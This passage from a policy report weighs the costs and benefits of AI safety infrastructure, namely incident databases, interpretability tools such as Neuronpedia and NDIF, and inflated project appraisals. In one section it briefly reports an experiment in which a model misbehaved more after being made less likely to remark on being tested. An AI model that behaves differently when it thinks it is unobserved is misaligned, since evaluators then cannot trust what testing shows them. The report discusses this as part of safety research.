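Near misses provide more data than accidents because they are much more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. A fall in near misses is encouraging if the reporting rate is steady and near misses have the same causes as accidents. Nobody knows whether the second condition holds for AI catastrophes.

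Measuring fixes directly may be more practical. Investigators could return a year later to ask which developers had changed something, and test whether the fault was still there. They could also count repeats of incidents that the database had already explained. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic similar questions about how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

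### Costs outside the database's budget

The £5 million in the example covers only the database. Developers also spend time writing reports and putting lessons into practice, and attackers may read what the database publishes.

| Change to the example | Benefits (£m) | Costs (£m) | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Each report takes £10,000 of engineers' and lawyers' time | 6 | 7 | 0.9 |
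| Each adopted lesson costs £0.5 million to put into practice | 6 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Published details lead to one attack that does £2 million of harm | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| All three extra costs | 4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| All three extra costs, with 60% adoption | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

Even with 60 per cent adoption, the database would then only break even. Duplicate reporting could raise the cost further. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements. California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which would avoid some of the duplication.

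McGregor thinks companies hold back largely because of lawsuits. An honest, detailed account of what went wrong can help a victim's lawyer, and a court may order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome. Compensation transfers money from companies to victims, so it is not itself a cost to society, but legal fees are, and so is the loss of any safety work that companies avoid for fear of creating evidence. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records, so a badly designed reporting duty could leave investigators with less information than before.

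Legal protection can encourage reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But victims may need the same reports to prove their case. The European Commission has taken a milder approach by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This alone does not keep the reported facts out of court.

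Protecting trade secrets also conflicts with sharing detail. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Developers would probably disclose less without such protection, but if it is too strict, other developers don't get enough detail to fix their own systems, and adoption falls.

Attackers gain most from a report when several AI systems share the flaw and nobody has fixed it yet. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports in a standard format and send them to every affected company. It could do this before the details became public, which would reduce the risk of attacks and inform the people able to act. They also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, because some researchers now keep quiet about flaws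 or tell only one company. The centre would still have to decide how long to wait for a slow developer while people went on using a system it knew to be faulty.

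## Appraising interpretability tools

A test can show that a model gives dangerous answers, and interpretability tools help researchers work out why.

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers record the activations while the model reads thousands of texts, then look for patterns, such as a number that rises whenever the text mentions Texas. Many of these numbers seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into simpler components called features. To check what a feature does, they raise or lower it, which they call steering, and see whether the language model's answers change.

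### The main shared tools in 2026

Neuronpedia is a free website where anyone can search more than 50 million features and steer models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023, and its funders include Anthropic and several philanthropies. It has no advertising, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) mentions no plans to make money. Usage is hard to measure from outside. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, 794 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub by April 2026, but most visitors never need the code.

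Circuit-tracing tools follow the steps a model takes between a question and its answer. A graph might show that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first identifies Texas and then Austin. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws such graphs for popular open-weight models, which anyone can download. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work, together with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

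Few universities can afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps copies running for many researchers to share (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Researchers write their experiments with a free library, NNsight, and send them to NDIF's computers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project (NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*). The NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, and the grant runs until April 2028 (HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*).

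NDIF counts more than 100 universities and labs on its website, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. If all of them use it, the award comes to at most $90,000 for each over four years. An appraiser could ask whether a typical institution gains that much. The true cost is higher than the award, though, because NDIF also runs on DeltaAI, a public supercomputer in Illinois.

Other tools have continued with much less funding. Bryce Meyer received $50,000 in 2023 to work on open-source interpretability tools and $30,000 in 2025 to keep TransformerLens going between larger grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*.

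The tools also depend on one another. Researchers can now use NNsight to run the circuit-tracing library on many more models, and then view the graphs on Neuronpedia. If each project claimed a paper that used all three as a benefit, an appraiser who added up their claims would count the paper three times.

Business as usual includes a growing private industry. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million in February 2026, nearly 17 times NDIF's award. Goodfire adapted existing software to build its own system for studying a trillion-parameter model, so it would probably manage without a public tool. Academics have fewer alternatives. A survey of 184 interpretability studies, described in the Northeastern conference poster *NDIF*, found a 40 per cent gap in scores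 on a general knowledge test between the models researchers usually study and the most advanced ones.

### Rebuilding a tool once, or once for every user

Free tools have no price, but analysts can value them by replacement cost or usage value. Replacement cost is what it would cost to write the software again, and usage value is what all the users together would otherwise have to pay.

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the replacement cost and usage value of widely used open-source software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). The abstract, as quoted by Willison (2024), puts the replacement cost at $4.15 billion and the usage value at $8.8 trillion. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because it counts what it would cost every firm to write its own copy of every package it uses. If a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 firms use it, its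 replacement cost is $1 million and its usage value is $2 billion. The ratio is in effect the average number of firms using each package, weighted by the cost of writing each package.

Few firms would do this. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if free software disappeared, some companies would write replacements and sell them to everyone else. Whitacre cites an appendix where Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate the value in this case at only $177 million. That seems too low for what buyers would pay, since sellers could not recover $4.15 billion in development costs from $177 million in revenue. But the objection to the $8.8 trillion figure still holds, because a user gains only the difference between the free tool and their next-best option, which may be a cheap product or another free tool.

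Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also found that 5 per cent of open-source developers create 96 per cent of the usage value. Interpretability tools may likewise depend on a few people. If so, a small grant for upkeep could protect a large benefit.

### What the Large Hadron Collider was worth

Physicists use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to study matter at the smallest scales. Nobody knows whether its discoveries will ever have a practical use. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) still carried out a full cost-benefit analysis by identifying who benefits from the collider in ways that don't depend on using its discoveries. They estimated the cost at €13.5 billion and the benefits at €16.4 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2.

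| Benefit | € billion | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.5 | Higher pay over 40-year careers for 36,800 students and young researchers |
| Free software | 3.3 | Costs that outside users avoided |
| Knowledge for its own sake | 3.2 | A survey of what 1,027 students would pay towards the research |
| Visits, media and websites | 2.1 | The time and money people spent on them |
| Spillovers to suppliers | 2.0 | Extra profits on sales to other customers |
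| Publications | 0.3 | Mainly the salary cost of outside papers that cite the collider's results |
| Practical uses of unknown discoveries | 0 | Left out because nobody could estimate them |

The publications figure is small because Florio and colleagues value a paper at what it costs to produce. The value of the collider's own papers therefore equals their authors' salaries, and the two cancel out. This method assigns no more value to a paper that makes AI safer than to a useless one that took as long to write.

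The training estimate relies on former students' guesses of how much the experience had raised their pay, which averaged 9.3 per cent. Florio and colleagues add 2.5 percentage points because some students move to better-paid jobs outside research. An appraiser of AI safety tools should be wary of copying this step, because if a researcher learned on NDIF and then left safety work to build more powerful models, the higher salary would be counted as a benefit.

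Suppliers gain when they learn something from a difficult order that helps them sell to others. Earlier surveys suggested that each €1 of high-tech orders led to roughly €3 of extra sales, on which suppliers earned a margin of about 13 per cent, or 39 cents. An interpretability project buys mostly computing time and standard chips, so its suppliers would probably learn much less.

The software estimate is the most relevant to interpretability, but it is shaky. For ROOT, a program for analysing data, Florio and colleagues assume that each outside user saves about €1,500 a year on a commercial licence, although they note that some could have used the free program R and saved nothing. For GEANT4, which simulates how particles pass through matter, they assume that any research centre that had not helped write it would otherwise have paid the full cost of developing something similar. This assumption,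 which is also behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, makes GEANT4 worth €2.8 billion, 80 times what it cost to write. Without the benefits from free software, the collider would show a net loss of about €0.4 billion instead of a net gain of €2.9 billion.

Florio and colleagues set the practical value of unknown discoveries at zero because any other number would be a guess. Einstein's theories of relativity now help make satellite navigation work, but nobody could have put a price on that in 1905. Leaving such benefits out makes sense for a collider whose other benefits already exceed its costs. Interpretability researchers, however, are mainly trying to discover how AI models work, so an appraisal that values future discoveries at zero leaves out the main reason for the spending.

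### One library, three methods

Suppose a shared interpretability library costs £4 million over five years, with £2 million for writing it and £2 million for upkeep, hosting and training. Rebuilding it separately for each of the 200 research teams that use it would cost £400 million.

An analyst can estimate a more realistic usage value by asking what the teams would do without the library. Suppose 20 would write a smaller version for £200,000 each, 100 would switch to another free library and lose £5,000 worth of time each, and 80 would give up work worth £10,000 to each of them. The usage value is then the sum of £4 million, £0.5 million and £0.8 million, or £5.3 million.

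Under the collider method, the analyst adds the other gains to this £5.3 million. Suppose 100 students each gain £20,000 in lifetime pay from learning to use the library, a total of £2 million. Outside papers that build on the results add £0.5 million. High-tech orders worth £0.5 million bring suppliers £0.2 million in extra profit. The total is £8 million, twice the cost.

| Measure | Today (£m) | If code costs a fifth as much to write (£m) |
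|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Usage value if every team rebuilt the library | 400 | 80 |
| Usage value against the next-best option | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Collider method | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Cost of the library | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Replacement cost is a poor measure of benefit because it would be £2 million even if nobody used the library. It is more useful as an upper limit on what a government should pay for a copy.

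### When AI writes the software

The last column of the table reflects a change since Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou published their estimates in 2024. In March 2025, a single instruction to an AI coding tool was enough to build a new app from Neuronpedia's components (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). By August 2026, Neuronpedia's team had built a new engine for running interpretability experiments "with carefully directed and validated AI assistance" (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). On one large model, the engine handles over 40 times as much work as a standard library in the same time.

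In the example, the replacement cost falls by four fifths, but the 200 teams still use the library for the same research. An official who valued the library by its replacement cost would wrongly conclude that it had become much less useful.

The case for a grant changes because the 20 teams that would have written their own version could now write it for £40,000 each. The net benefit falls from £4 million to £2.4 million, but the ratio stays at 2.0 because the library also costs less. If AI made code almost free, the remaining benefits would be about £4 million and the cost £2 million.

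AI also does less to reduce some other costs. Large models still need expensive hardware, which is most of what NDIF offers. Somebody has to check that the software gives correct results. Lin's team compared the new engine's output with other engines' output on more than 50 models and found errors in several of the others. Twenty teams with their own AI-written versions would each have to repeat such checks or risk publishing mistakes. They would also have to maintain those versions. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discusses in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, organisations spent about 60 hours per release maintaining each of their own modified copies of open-source programs.

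### Have the tools changed a safety decision?

None of the three methods counts avoided harm. The library would be worth the same £8 million whether its users had uncovered a dangerous fault or learned nothing about safety. As with a test suite, the safety benefit depends on whether somebody makes a better decision.

Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a promising case. The model sometimes misbehaved more after researchers made it less likely to remark on being tested. A company deciding whether to release a model would want to know that, and could not learn it just by reading the model's answers. But Anthropic released the model, and the experiment alone does not show whether the result changed the safeguards or the timing of the release. To claim a benefit, an appraiser would need to know what Anthropic would have decided without the experiment.

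It was also Anthropic's work on its own model. Neuronpedia and NDIF host open-weight models, so outsiders cannot use them to inspect a closed model before its release. A shared tool could usually affect a release decision only if researchers developed a method on an open model and the closed model's developer then adopted it. An appraiser could look for examples of this, which would be much better evidence than bookmarks or citations.

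Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the tools' results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a tool finds a "deception" feature as often in random networks as in trained ones, the finding is no reason to delay a release. A funder could require every tool to pass this check, which should cost little.

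Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is far more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. The best-known evidence against this was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

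These views are partly compatible, since someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them produce a decision. But the dispute affects which tools are worth funding. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study neurons directly, much of Neuronpedia's collection of sparse-autoencoder features could become obsolete. A general library such as NNsight would still be useful, because researchers can record neurons with it as easily as features.

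Lin makes a different case for Neuronpedia and argues that raising the probability of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01 per cent would save many lives on average. Reducing the risk of a £1 trillion catastrophe by that much would be worth £100 million, 25 times the cost of the library in the example. But Lin offers the 0.01 per cent as a hypothetical, not an estimate.

### Tools that may also make models more capable

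Public funders may want interpretability research to make models more capable as well as safer. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists helping to "advance the next generation of AI innovation" among NDIF's expected benefits. Someone who thinks faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe would count the same effect as a harm. Developers are also interested in this research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. That interest could be in safety, capability or both.

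Others expect shared tools to speed up capability research only slightly, as Blomquist and colleagues' recommendations imply. Leading labs have their own tools, so a free library probably speeds up their capability research less than it helps academics. Some capability research may also have helped interpretability. Cammarata reports that changes designed to help image models learn better also made their neurons easier to understand.

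The second view seems more plausible for a tool that mainly serves universities, but it is hard to be confident. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba all have material on Neuronpedia, so its users include AI companies as well as outsiders.

An appraiser can at least avoid counting faster capability research as a safety benefit. In the example, suppose five of the 20 teams that save £200,000 each use the library to build more powerful models. Leaving out their savings reduces the benefits from £8 million to £7 million, which still easily exceeds the costs. Counting the danger as a cost has a much larger effect. If the library raised the probability of a £1 trillion catastrophe by four in a million, the expected harm would cancel the £4 million net benefit.

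This possibility also means that valuing unknown discoveries at zero may not be cautious. Florio and colleagues could call it cautious because they assumed that new knowledge of physics would never do more harm than good. An interpretability discovery might make models more dangerous, so its value could be negative.

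## How such appraisals are inflated, and what limits it

The results for the hypothetical test suite, database and library all depend on a few uncertain assumptions, and the people who choose such assumptions often want the project to go ahead. No one appears to have compared forecasts with actual outcomes for AI safety tools, so the best evidence on how inaccurate appraisals are comes from roads, railways, dams and other public works.

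### What happened to 2,062 public projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, using records from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual cost by the cost planners forecast when they decided to build. They did the same for benefits, usually measured by first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a new line.

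| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefit shortfall | Implied overstatement of the benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 58% | 236% |
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 11% | 120% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 19% | 68% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 6% | 45% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 4% | 38% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 1% | 37% |
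| Roads | 869 | 24% | 4% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If a railway costs 1.40 times the forecast and carries 0.66 times the passengers, its true benefit-cost ratio is 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or 47 per cent of the forecast ratio, so the forecast ratio was 112 per cent too high.

Flyvbjerg and Bester put the overstatement at roughly 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project. That range fits railways and dams, but the averages imply less than 50 per cent for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, which make up about two thirds of the projects with cost data. The figure for bus rapid transit is the least reliable because it comes from six projects with cost data and four with benefit data.

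Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have data on both costs and benefits, so the last column mostly compares the costs of some projects with the benefits of others. Flyvbjerg and Bester repeated their statistical tests on the 327 and got similar results. They suspect that actual performance is worse, because the owners of badly run projects often do not release their figures.

On average, planners underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits of every type of project, and their forecasts did not improve over the 86 years. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 per cent more than forecast but brought 90 per cent more benefits. In about four projects out of five, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

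### Optimism, deceit or selection

Flyvbjerg and Bester told the chief executive of a large infrastructure company that a high-speed railway had gone over budget because its planners assumed it would escape the problems common on such projects. The executive had blamed slow construction, unexpected geology in the tunnels and rising prices. A team whose test suite goes out of date after a year could similarly blame an unusually capable new model, even though most benchmarks last about a year.

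Some planners know that their figures are wrong. Executives in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors. Flyvbjerg has argued in earlier work that honest mistakes cannot explain the general pattern, because they would make estimates too high as often as too low.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that this argument fails once somebody uses the forecasts to choose projects. Suppose ten proposed safety tools would each bring £10 million of benefits. Two tools each have forecasts of £6 million, £8 million, £10 million, £12 million and £14 million, so the forecasts are right on average. A ministry funds every tool with a forecast above £11 million. It expects an average of £13 million from the four tools it funds and gets £10 million, even though nobody has lied or been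 systematically optimistic.

If the ministry reacts by raising the threshold to £13 million, it funds two tools, expects £14 million from each and still gets £10 million, so the stricter test widens the gap between forecast and result. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove this for any process in which a higher forecast improves a project's chances, even if politics also plays a part.

They then estimated how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden. They treated the official figures as true, added random errors, and then selected the 100 proposals with the highest benefit-cost ratios. The selected projects' costs were understated and their benefits overstated by about 15 per cent each when the typical error was 30 per cent, and by about 30 per cent each when it was 50 per cent. The bias also grew as competition increased. Average cost overruns in 21 earlier studies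 ranged from zero to 50 per cent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that promoters deceive, but argue that overruns alone do not prove it. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that selection may affect their data. The three explanations can all be true of the same project, and researchers cannot use the database to separate them.

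Selection is probably strong in AI safety, since more than 100 proposals competed for one round of the AI Safety Fund. A funder of small tools could measure the effect of selection far more easily than a railway ministry could. It could fund a few proposals by lottery, regardless of their forecasts, and compare their results with those of proposals chosen on merit. If the lottery winners also fell far short of their forecasts, the forecasts would be biased even before selection.

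### Can a bad forecast still be a good project?

Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepts that forecasts of construction costs and first-year use contain large errors. But he argues that a full cost-benefit analysis also covers running costs, pollution and wider benefits, so these errors match the error in the benefit-cost ratio only under strict conditions. For example, benefits must be proportional to use and stay at their first-year level.

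Flyvbjerg and Bester defend measuring use in the first year by arguing that early shortfalls tend to last. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel still had only 45 per cent of the passengers forecast for its opening year. First-year use could be a worse guide for software with network externalities. If one lab a year adopts the common test format, first-year use would greatly understate use in the tenth year.

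Välilä's other objection is that a project can fall well short of its forecast and still be worth building. Suppose planners expect a project to cost £100 million and bring £20 million of benefits a year for 25 years. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the forecast ratio of benefits to costs is 3.1. If the cost turns out 43 per cent higher and the benefits 17 per cent lower, the averages when each type of project has equal weight, the ratio falls to 1.8. The forecast ratio was 72 per cent too high, but the benefits still comfortably exceed the costs.

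Välilä ran 1,000 such calculations, with first-year benefits between 10 and 50 per cent of the forecast construction cost and discount rates between 4 and 10 per cent. The average project had a positive net value in 87.5 per cent of them, and the average bus rapid transit project in 51 per cent. These percentages do not estimate how many real projects paid off, because Välilä chose the benefit range, says that major infrastructure may well fall below it, and leaves out running costs. Still, the calculations show that Flyvbjerg and Bester go too far when they call such appraisals "worse than worthless".

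Eliasson and Fosgerau reach a similar view from their Swedish data. Even when the forecasts had large errors, the projects with the highest forecast ratios did much better on average than projects chosen at random. Inflated ratios can therefore still help officials rank projects, if all promoters inflate by about the same amount. They are much less useful for deciding whether one unusual project, such as the first public AI test suite, is worth its cost.

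### High Speed 2's £15 billion a year

High Speed 2 (HS2) was planned as a railway from London to Birmingham and on to Manchester and Leeds. In a September 2013 report for the government-owned company in charge of the line, the consultancy KPMG estimated that HS2 could raise British output by £15 billion a year by 2037. The government's own appraisal that autumn put the wider economic benefits at a total of about £13 billion over sixty years, after discounting.

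KPMG compared places across Britain and found that those with better transport links were more productive. It then calculated how much more productive each place would become if HS2 improved its links. The weakness is that well-connected places tend to have more skilled workers, larger firms and better roads as well as better railways, among other differences.

Henry Overman of the London School of Economics objected that KPMG could not separate the effect of rail from that of other transport, and had in effect made up a way to divide the gain between them. Dan Graham, whose team estimated the elasticities that British transport appraisals use, also considered the statistical work unreliable. KPMG itself acknowledged that it had assumed transport was the only constraint on firms that wanted to move, although a shortage of land or skilled workers might also stop them.

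The £15 billion was a net national total, with some places gaining at others' expense. The BBC later obtained local figures under freedom of information law, which showed that KPMG expected more than fifty places to lose output. The public could not see this displacement when ministers quoted only the total.

A promoter of AI safety tools could easily repeat KPMG's mistake. Suppose labs that run twice as many tests have half as many accidents. Those labs may also have more safety staff and more cautious managers, so a test suite that doubled testing at a careless lab might reduce accidents by much less.

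The estimate also assumed that the government would build the whole network. By October 2023 it had cancelled the lines to Manchester and Leeds, which accounted for much of the expected benefit to the north of England, so nobody can now check KPMG's figure against the results.

### The Elizabeth line after it opened

London's Elizabeth line, built under the name Crossrail, is a better test because it has been completed. The 2011 business case put its benefit-cost ratio at about 2, excluding wider benefits. The line was due to open in December 2018 and had £14.8 billion in funding. It opened in May 2022, began running its full timetable a year later, and cost nearly £19 billion. Costs overran by more than a quarter in cash terms, somewhat less than the average for railways.

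The Elizabeth line has nevertheless attracted many passengers. Transport for London's *Evidencing the value of the Elizabeth line*, published in December 2024, reports 210 million journeys in 2023/24, up from 138 million the year before. Use exceeded the most optimistic post-pandemic forecast and was closest to the pre-pandemic one. The pre-pandemic forecast is the fairer comparison, because planners lowered the later forecasts on account of the pandemic, which made them easier to exceed.

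The benefit-cost ratio was still 1.9 on 2021 estimates, again without wider benefits. A rise of a quarter in costs alone would have cut a ratio of 2 to 1.6, so other assumptions presumably became more favourable to the line. Both ratios are also forecasts, and most of the benefits are still in the future because Transport for London appraises the line over sixty years.

Journey counts can also mislead. About 35 per cent of the line's passengers moved from the Underground, the Docklands Light Railway or other trains. They are not new public transport users, though they still benefit if their journeys are faster, and they leave more room for others. Another 38 per cent either had not travelled before or came from a source that Transport for London could not identify. In a survey, 14 per cent of customers said they would travel less if the line had not opened.

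The wider claims are weaker. Transport for London credits the railway with 55,000 new homes and notes that 60 per cent of London's employment growth between 2015 and 2022 happened within a kilometre of the railway's stations. Nearly all of that growth came before the railway opened. Some firms may have moved in anticipation, but the stations also serve the City and Canary Wharf, where jobs would probably have grown anyway. Some of the homes may have displaced building elsewhere.

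Transport for London plans further studies of these effects and expects them to take several years. An AI test suite may not last that long, so its funder would need to use measures that produce results within months, such as how many labs run the tests and how often a test result leads a lab to change a release.

### How 1.2 becomes 4.0

Suppose an honest analyst expects a shared test suite to cost £10 million and bring £12 million of benefits, including £6 million that labs save and pass on to customers through lower prices. The analyst assumes that half of the eligible labs will join. The promoter then makes three changes.

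| Change | Benefits (£m) | Costs (£m) | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Count the £6 million again as a gain to customers | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Assume that all eligible labs join, which doubles the benefits | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Trim the costs by a tenth | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |

Counting the savings twice is wrong, but the other changes are matters of judgement, and a promoter could defend each of them. The benefits rise by half and then double, and the lower cost raises the ratio by a further ninth. These effects multiply, so the final ratio is more than three times the honest one.

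An official who knows about Flyvbjerg and Bester's findings might correct the ratio of 4.0. If it is 50 per cent too high, the corrected ratio is 4.0 ÷ 1.5, or 2.7. If it is 200 per cent too high, the corrected ratio is 4.0 ÷ 3, or 1.3, which still slightly overstates the suite's value.

Applying the same correction to an honest proposal could make its costs appear to exceed its benefits. A benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.8 when divided by 1.5, and to 0.4 when divided by 3. Analysts who expected officials to apply the correction to everyone would also have a reason to inflate their figures first. Officials would do better to examine each assumption separately. They could find and remove double counting by reading the calculation, and test the membership forecast by asking labs to sign up before the grant is paid.

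### The easiest assumptions to stretch

Appraisals of dams are inflated mainly by underestimating costs, which on average turn out to be nearly twice the forecast. In AI safety, a promoter can exaggerate other figures more, above all the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. Claiming that a tool lowers its probability by one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 raises the estimated benefit from £10 million to £100 million. No later event could show which claim was right.

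Adoption forecasts are almost as easy to inflate, and adoption largely determines the value of tools with network externalities, such as the common test format. But an inflated membership forecast becomes obvious within a year or two, so a promoter who expects to apply for another grant has some reason to be careful.

The estimated benefit can range from its full value to zero depending on additionality, the share of the benefit that would not have occurred without the shared infrastructure. Outsiders find this share hard to check because only the labs know what they would have built anyway.

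Labs may gain from understating or overstating the testing they would do without public support. A lab that wants a subsidised test suite has reason to say it would never pay for one itself, while a lab that wants to avoid compulsory testing has reason to say it already runs such tests, which makes a public suite look redundant. An official could compare what the same company has told the grant-making department and the regulator.

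Evaluators gain if officials believe that existing tests catch most dangerous models, and sellers of replacement questions gain if officials believe that tests become outdated quickly. Both beliefs may be true, but an independent team should test them. Grant seekers have reason to assume a high probability of catastrophe and to leave out upkeep, which can cost several times as much as building a test suite. Officials also have a stake in the result if a minister has already announced the project.

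Opponents can use the same methods to lower the ratio. The honest estimates of £12 million in benefits and £10 million in costs give a ratio of 1.2. If an opponent claims that half of the benefits would have happened anyway, the ratio falls to 0.6. Adding £2 million to the costs for the labs' staff time cuts it to 0.5. An opponent can also count only the benefits to UK residents, which British rules allow, or treat every benefit without a price as worth nothing, which the rules do not allow.

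Flyvbjerg and Bester's data cannot show how common this kind of understatement is, because when opponents succeed, nobody builds the project and there is no result to compare with the forecast. A funder that corrects only for optimism may therefore reject some good tools without learning that they were good.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting corrects a forecast using the actual results of similar past projects. The analyst chooses a class of projects, measures how far each one missed its forecast, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Suppose half of a ministry's past software projects overran by more than 20 per cent, and a tenth by more than 80 per cent. A new project estimated at £10 million would then need a budget of £12 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £18 million for a nine-in-ten chance.

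Britain and Denmark require the method for some transport projects, and independent tests have generally found that it improves forecasts. The UK government asks public bodies to base their adjustments on their own past errors, or on those of similar bodies, and provides generic values for bodies with no record.

Part of an AI safety appraisal does have a reference class, namely IT projects. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 of them and found an average cost overrun of 27 per cent. About one in six overran by 200 per cent on average. At the average overrun, the honest suite costs £12.7 million and its ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.94. At a 200 per cent overrun, it costs about £30 million and the ratio is 0.4. The projects predate AI writing much of the code, so the figures may now be too high for development, though probably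 not for upkeep.

Adoption is harder to forecast, because the analyst has to decide which past schemes are similar. Confidential incident reporting succeeded in American aviation but attracted few railway companies, so promoters and opponents of a new scheme would choose different comparisons. Officials can limit this by choosing the comparison group before anyone calculates the result, and by using several groups if they disagree about which is right.

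There is no reference class for the catastrophes a tool prevents. The average error in railway forecasts has no bearing on a guess about extinction, so using it to adjust that guess would only look rigorous. Analysts would do better to apply reference class forecasting to costs, delays and adoption, and to leave the effect on catastrophes as a switching value.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also point out that if officials add the same percentage to every project's costs, the ranking does not change, so with a fixed budget they fund the same projects as before. The adjustment still helps them set aside enough money. Adjusting costs improves their choice of projects only when they know that some kinds of project miss their cost estimates by more than others.

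### Audits, ranges and planned evaluations

Flyvbjerg and Bester also want independent audits, free of politics and open to the public and the press. An auditor could find the double counting in the inflated suite within an hour, and could compare the suite's budget with those of similar tools. Overman and Graham did much the same for KPMG's estimate without being asked, but they could do so only because KPMG had published its method.

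Independent auditors are harder to find in AI safety. Many of the people who understand a test suite well enough to audit its appraisal are employed by labs or evaluators, or depend on the same few philanthropies as the applicants. One remedy is to pair an economist who has no stake in AI with a technical expert from a different part of the field. They could not verify a probability of catastrophe as they would an ordinary figure, but they could make the promoter say who chose it and recalculate the result with other values.

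Penalties could make forecasters more careful, and Flyvbjerg and Bester want forecasters to have a personal stake in being accurate. Investors in Sydney's Lane Cove toll tunnel went to court after traffic came to less than half the forecast. A small AI non-profit could not survive such a lawsuit, and the threat would probably drive away honest applicants along with careless ones. A funder could instead hold back part of a grant until the forecast number of labs had joined. This works for forecasts of adoption and costs, but not for claims about catastrophes, which nobody can check.

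Publishing a range makes it harder to hide a guess behind a single number. The UK government asks for a central estimate with the lowest and highest reasonable values. For the test suite, an official might publish a central ratio of 1.2 and a range from 0.5 to 2.4, where 2.4 assumes full membership and no double counting. But supporters will then quote 2.4 and opponents will quote 0.5. A reader learns more if the official also gives the ratio for each level of membership, because the dispute is then about how many labs will join.

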